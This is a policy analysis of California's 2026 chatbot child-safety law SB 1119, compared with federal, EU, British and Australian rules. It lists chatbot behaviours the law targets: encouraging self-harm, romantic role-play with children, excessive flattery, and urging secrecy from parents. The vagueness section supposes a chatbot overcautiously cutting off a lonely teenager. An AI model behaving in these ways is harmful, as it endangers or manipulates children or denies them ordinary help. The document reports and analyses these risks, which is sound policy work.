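Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, AB 1709, makes social media companies either drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Newsom said parents "can't compete" with the companies' engineering and algorithms.

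The chatbot law in the package, SB 1119, is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Its final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces AB 1064's test with a duty to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, and telling a child to hide their chatbot use. A company that takes such measures can therefore comply even if its chatbot sometimes behaves in these ways.

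| Provision | Does it depend on a parent? | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot | No | July 2027 |
| Crisis referrals and measures against the listed behaviours | No | July 2027 |
| Push notifications off, one hour per session, two hours a day | No, but only a parent can change these settings | July 2027 |
| Memory of earlier chats off | No, but only a parent can turn it on | July 2027 |
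| No sale of children's data from the chatbot | No | July 2027 |
| Switching off the chatbot for a child under 16 | Yes | July 2027 |
| Alert about an imminent threat of self-harm | Yes, and the company may offer a direct line to a helpline instead | July 2027 |
| Independent audit every two years | No | 2029, or 2032 for companies with under $500 million in revenue |

A company may leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective guardrails, such as ones that stop the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations on risky topics.

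A child whose parents do nothing gets the strictest settings, because the defaults can't change unless a parent's account is linked. When ChatGPT launched parental controls in 2025, by contrast, unlinked teenagers got fewer protections than linked ones. Strict defaults also give teenagers a reason to ask for a link. A 16-year-old who wants a third hour with a chatbot has to involve a parent, which might raise uptake more than any reminder email, though other teenagers will claim to be adults.

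The time limits should affect few teenagers if OpenAI's figure of under 15 minutes of average daily use is right. They would mostly affect the heaviest users, who probably include many of those at risk of depending on a chatbot. But each limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager could spend two hours on ChatGPT and then two more on Gemini.

To comply, OpenAI would have to give ChatGPT a default daily limit and turn off memory by default, at least for under-16s.

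### Where SB 1119 still relies on parents

Under the final text, a company that decides there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent, give the child a quick way to connect with a crisis helpline, or both. A company can therefore comply without ever alerting a parent, by putting a helpline call button in the chat. This is weaker than the rule Lecher describes, which would require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

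If the company does send an alert, it must tell the child, and it may not use the alert to meet this duty if notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. That exception covers the abusive father discussed earlier, but only if the company knows about the abuse.

Under a separate provision, once a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This would help families like the Garcias, who struggled to see their son's last messages. But the provision has no explicit exception for abusive parents, and a child who survives may still live with one.

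SB 1119 also relies on parents to establish a child's age. A company can use an age signal from the child's phone or computer under AB 1043, a 2025 law that takes effect in 2027. A parent who sets up a child's device enters the child's age, and the device sends apps an age bracket without identifying the child. A child who uses a parent's phone, or whose parent entered the wrong year, may look like an adult to the app. If the company gets no usable signal, it must determine the user's age itself under an earlier law on social media feeds.

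A company can instead skip age checks and apply the children's protections to everyone. Privacy groups tend to prefer this approach, but it would limit adults to two hours a day unless the company actually knew they were adults. A small companion app might accept that limit, but OpenAI almost certainly wouldn't.

### Enforcement and a possible gap

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and they don't have to show that any child was harmed. A company that negligently left push notifications on for 20,000 Californian children could therefore owe up to $100 million.

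Families can sue under this law only if a child suffers actual harm, and only over certain duties, such as crisis referrals, default settings and the listed behaviours. Emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. Families can't sue over a poor risk assessment or a wrong age estimate, although other laws may let them.

SB 1119 may leave a gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, but most of the replacement duties start on July 1, 2027. On a literal reading, the three-hour reminders and the rule on sexual material would lapse for those six months unless another law preserves them. The suicide protocol would stay in force.

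The legislature also softened the bill over the summer. The table compares the version the Assembly committee analysed in July with the one Newsom signed.

| | Version of June 25 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any harm the bill covers | As soon as practicable, for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; a helpline connection can replace it |
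| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" answers | No "excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |
| Punitive damages | Listed | Not listed |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Required | Not required |

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that a late amendment also narrowed the situations in which families could sue. It is unclear whether OpenAI was involved in that change.

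### Why OpenAI supported the law

OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots earlier in 2026, but halted it after child-safety groups objected to its contents and the process. SB 1119 builds on the same framework. In a letter to Newsom, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, praised protections that "apply automatically to teen users" and teenagers' continued access to ChatGPT.

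In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition called an early version of the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless the legislature made changes.

The lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026) gives a practical reason for a large company to support such a law. Safety controls cost money, so companies that build them prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI had already built a teen version, which would make compliance cheaper for it than for a start-up. That motive doesn't make the law bad, but it suggests that OpenAI's support is better evidence of the cost of compliance than of how well the law will protect children.

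California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described SB 1119 and a sister bill as protecting children and "empowering parents with proper tools". In the signed version, those tools mostly let parents relax protections that the company must provide.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered most of the same approaches, but none of the following bills appears to have become law.

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The House never voted on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. In December 2025, House Republicans introduced their own version that drops this duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have reasonable policies and procedures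 to address a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation, threats of violence and the sale of drugs.

Sponsors of the House version argued that it was more likely to survive in court. Supporters of the Senate bill, including bereaved parents, replied that it left out the most important part. They have a point, because a company can write a sensible policy and still design a harmful product. The House version would also override many state laws on the same subjects, so some children could have less protection than they do now.

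Neither version would do much about a chatbot like ChatGPT. The Senate bill covers social platforms, online games, messaging and video streaming. It might cover Meta AI inside Instagram, but a separate chatbot app isn't a forum where people post things for each other.

As introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and make chatbots state every 30 minutes that they aren't human. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. A Senate committee approved the bill in April 2026.

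The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Parents would deal with one or two stores rather than dozens of companies, but a parent whose teenager uses 40 apps would still receive about 40 requests. Approving ChatGPT for homework also wouldn't limit what it could later discuss with the teenager.

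Federal law could also override what the states have done. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because senators feared it would weaken child-safety laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The order excluded child-safety laws from the state laws he wanted Congress to override.

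The White House's 2026 framework is less clear on this point. It would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Because SB 1119 applies only to chatbots, a company could argue that it is an AI law rather than a generally applicable one. If that argument succeeded, a federal statute based on the framework might override SB 1119.

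### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. It recommends that platforms use tools for guardians to complement safety by design and safe defaults, rather than rely on those tools alone. It also recommends that platforms show minors clearly when a guardian is monitoring them, partly because some guardians may misuse the tools.

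This is probably the clearest official answer on whether parental controls can replace built-in safeguards. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Under the guidelines, platforms shouldn't turn on AI chatbots automatically for minors or push minors to use them. This would apply to Meta AI within Instagram. It is harder to apply to a separate chatbot like ChatGPT, because the act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't do that.

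In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents. This would leave the decision to parents during the years when most teenagers start using chatbots.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Since July 2025, the services it covers have had to assess risks to children and keep children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other, if it searches several websites, or if it generates pornography. The act covers Character.AI because users publish characters for others. A chatbot that only talks with users one-on-one and doesn't search the web can fall outside the act, even if its answers are dangerous.

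In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would help with child abuse images, for example. But a conversation that slowly makes a 14-year-old more dependent on a chatbot is legal, so only the act's separate duties on children's safety could cover it.

Australia has gone further on companion chatbots. Industry codes that its eSafety regulator registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026. They require companies, including those that run AI companion chatbots, to protect children from sexual material and content that promotes self-harm, and to check ages where the risk warrants it. Companies that breach them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes cover particular kinds of content, so an affectionate companion that never mentions sex or self-harm may comply.

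In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms. Parents can't consent to an exception, and only the companies face penalties. The ban doesn't cover standalone chatbot apps.

Such rules can lead users to look for ways around them. According to the California State Assembly, sign-ups for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 1,400% within hours of Britain's age checks starting. VPN traffic in Australia rose by 170% on the first day of its ban. Adults who didn't want to show an identity document probably account for much of the British surge, so these figures don't measure how many children got around the rules.

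### What a company has to prove

Small differences in wording can decide whether a law changes anything for a child. Here are four ways to draft a duty about self-harm.

| Wording of the duty | How a company could show it complied | How a child could still be unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Offer parents an alert | A working settings page | No parent turns it on |
| Show a helpline by default to users under 18 | Tests on accounts registered to minors | The company mistakes the child for an adult |
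| Take reasonable care to prevent self-harm | Records of its decisions, and expert opinion on what was reasonable | The company took care, but the safeguard failed |
| Refer at least 95% of minors who need help | A large set of test conversations | The child is among the other 5%, or the tests don't resemble real chats |

A company could fully comply with the first duty by offering a parental supervision tool, even if hardly any families used it. On Instagram in 2025, only 0.38% of young users had a supervising parent. Lawmakers could require companies to promote the tool, as SB 1119 does, or go further than SB 1119 and require them to publish how many families use it. Either requirement would make the duty more useful without making the chatbot's answers safer.

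The last duty comes closest to what parents want, and needs the most evidence. Suppose a regulator tests a chatbot with 20 conversations that call for a referral and passes it if it makes at least 18. A chatbot with a true referral rate of 88% would pass more than half the time. With 200 conversations and a pass mark of 184, the same chatbot would pass about 5% of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 95% would wrongly fail this longer test about 2% of the time. Someone must also decide which conversations call for a referral, and regularly write new ones so that companies can't train their models on the test.

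Even then, the regulator would measure referrals rather than children's health. To measure harm, it would need to know which users are minors and what happened to them afterwards, which would require far more data about teenagers than most privacy advocates would accept.

SB 1119 combines several of these methods. Its default settings are easy to check, but checking its listed behaviours requires testing and a judgement about what is reasonable. Companies must also reduce the risks they identify in their own assessments. That provision doesn't require them to reduce risks they never identified, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly. They must describe their methods, which should make obvious omissions harder to hide, but the first audits aren't due until 2029, when a child who was 14 when Newsom signed the law could be nearly 17.

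### Free speech

American companies have repeatedly challenged child-safety laws under the First Amendment. *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes California's 2026 package of bills as drawing on lessons from those cases.

The most relevant case concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which required companies to report on the risks their services posed to children and plan how to reduce them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge which lawful content might harm children and then limit it. A general duty of care is open to the same objection. If a platform must prevent anxiety in teenagers, its lawyers may tell it to remove posts about war or climate change.

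SB 1119 also requires risk assessments, so its opponents can cite that ruling. The state can answer that the assessments concern what the company's own product generates, not what other people post. That argument depends on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

The Assembly committee's analysis argues that constitutional protection for speech often doesn't cover AI output. It cites a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that this protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the decisions without a human. It also quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares restrictions on AI to restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped write the bill, so the analysis isn't neutral, but it includes the opposing view. The law professor Eugene Volokh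 and his co-authors point out that people sometimes carefully shape a model's answers to express their own views, and that courts would struggle to say how much human involvement is enough.

OpenAI's written rules for minors make the state's case harder, because training a model to follow them looks more like a human choice about expression than like the process the committee described, in which a machine predicts one word at a time. Teenagers also have a right to receive information, whether a person or a machine produces it.

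A California law that Newsom signed in October 2025 stops AI developers from escaping liability by claiming that the technology acted autonomously (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). A company's lawyers will certainly point out that this seems to conflict with the committee's suggestion that the machine's independence weakens the developer's claim to free speech. The two positions are compatible, though, because a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes without having expressed anything through them.

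Laws that rely on parents can also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, although parents could still buy the games for them. The court doubted that a state may keep speech from children just because their parents might disapprove. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked Texas's app-store law before it took effect, and Texas appealed. The judge compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy a book.

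The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept age checks for pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires them, because states may keep sexual material that is obscene for minors away from them. By that reasoning, courts seem fairly likely to uphold a rule against sexual role-play with children, but not one that keeps children from an ordinary conversation about history.

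SB 1119's time limits could be vulnerable for this reason. A 17-year-old who has used up her two hours can continue only if a parent changes the setting, so the limit works like a parental-consent law. The state can reply that the limit applies whatever she is talking about, and courts are more tolerant of rules that don't depend on content. The default on push notifications may be at greater risk. According to the California State Assembly, by March 2026 courts had blocked similar notification rules in a 2024 social media law but let its restrictions on algorithmic feeds stand.

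### Vagueness

A law can also be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it forbids. The design code prohibited manipulative designs that lead children to do something "materially detrimental" to their well-being. NetChoice argued that no company could know what that covered, and courts had blocked the rule too by March 2026.

Industry groups made the same complaint about SB 1119, which covers severe and foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child". They say children differ too much in age and resilience for the phrase to mean anything. But juries already decide how a reasonable child of a certain age would behave, and negligence law has always left companies to work out what care is reasonable. The objection is stronger when the rule restricts speech, because a cautious company will block lawful and useful answers.

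Some of the listed behaviours are clear enough for a company to train its chatbot to avoid them and for testers to check, such as simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be human. Others are less clear. If a 13-year-old describes an itchy rash and asks whether it is chickenpox, a chatbot that says it sounds like chickenpox and suggests telling a parent may have attempted a diagnosis, which the law prohibits. The ban on encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" could lead a chatbot to cut short a conversation with a lonely teenager who only wanted to talk about a bad day.

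More examples of permitted answers could have reduced this problem. The legislature addressed only one subject this way, stating that chatbots may still give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. SB 1119 doesn't give the attorney general broad power to write rules that add examples as cases come up, so companies may have to wait for the first lawsuits to find out what the law means. If a court strikes down one of the vaguer provisions, the rest of the law can survive because its provisions are severable.
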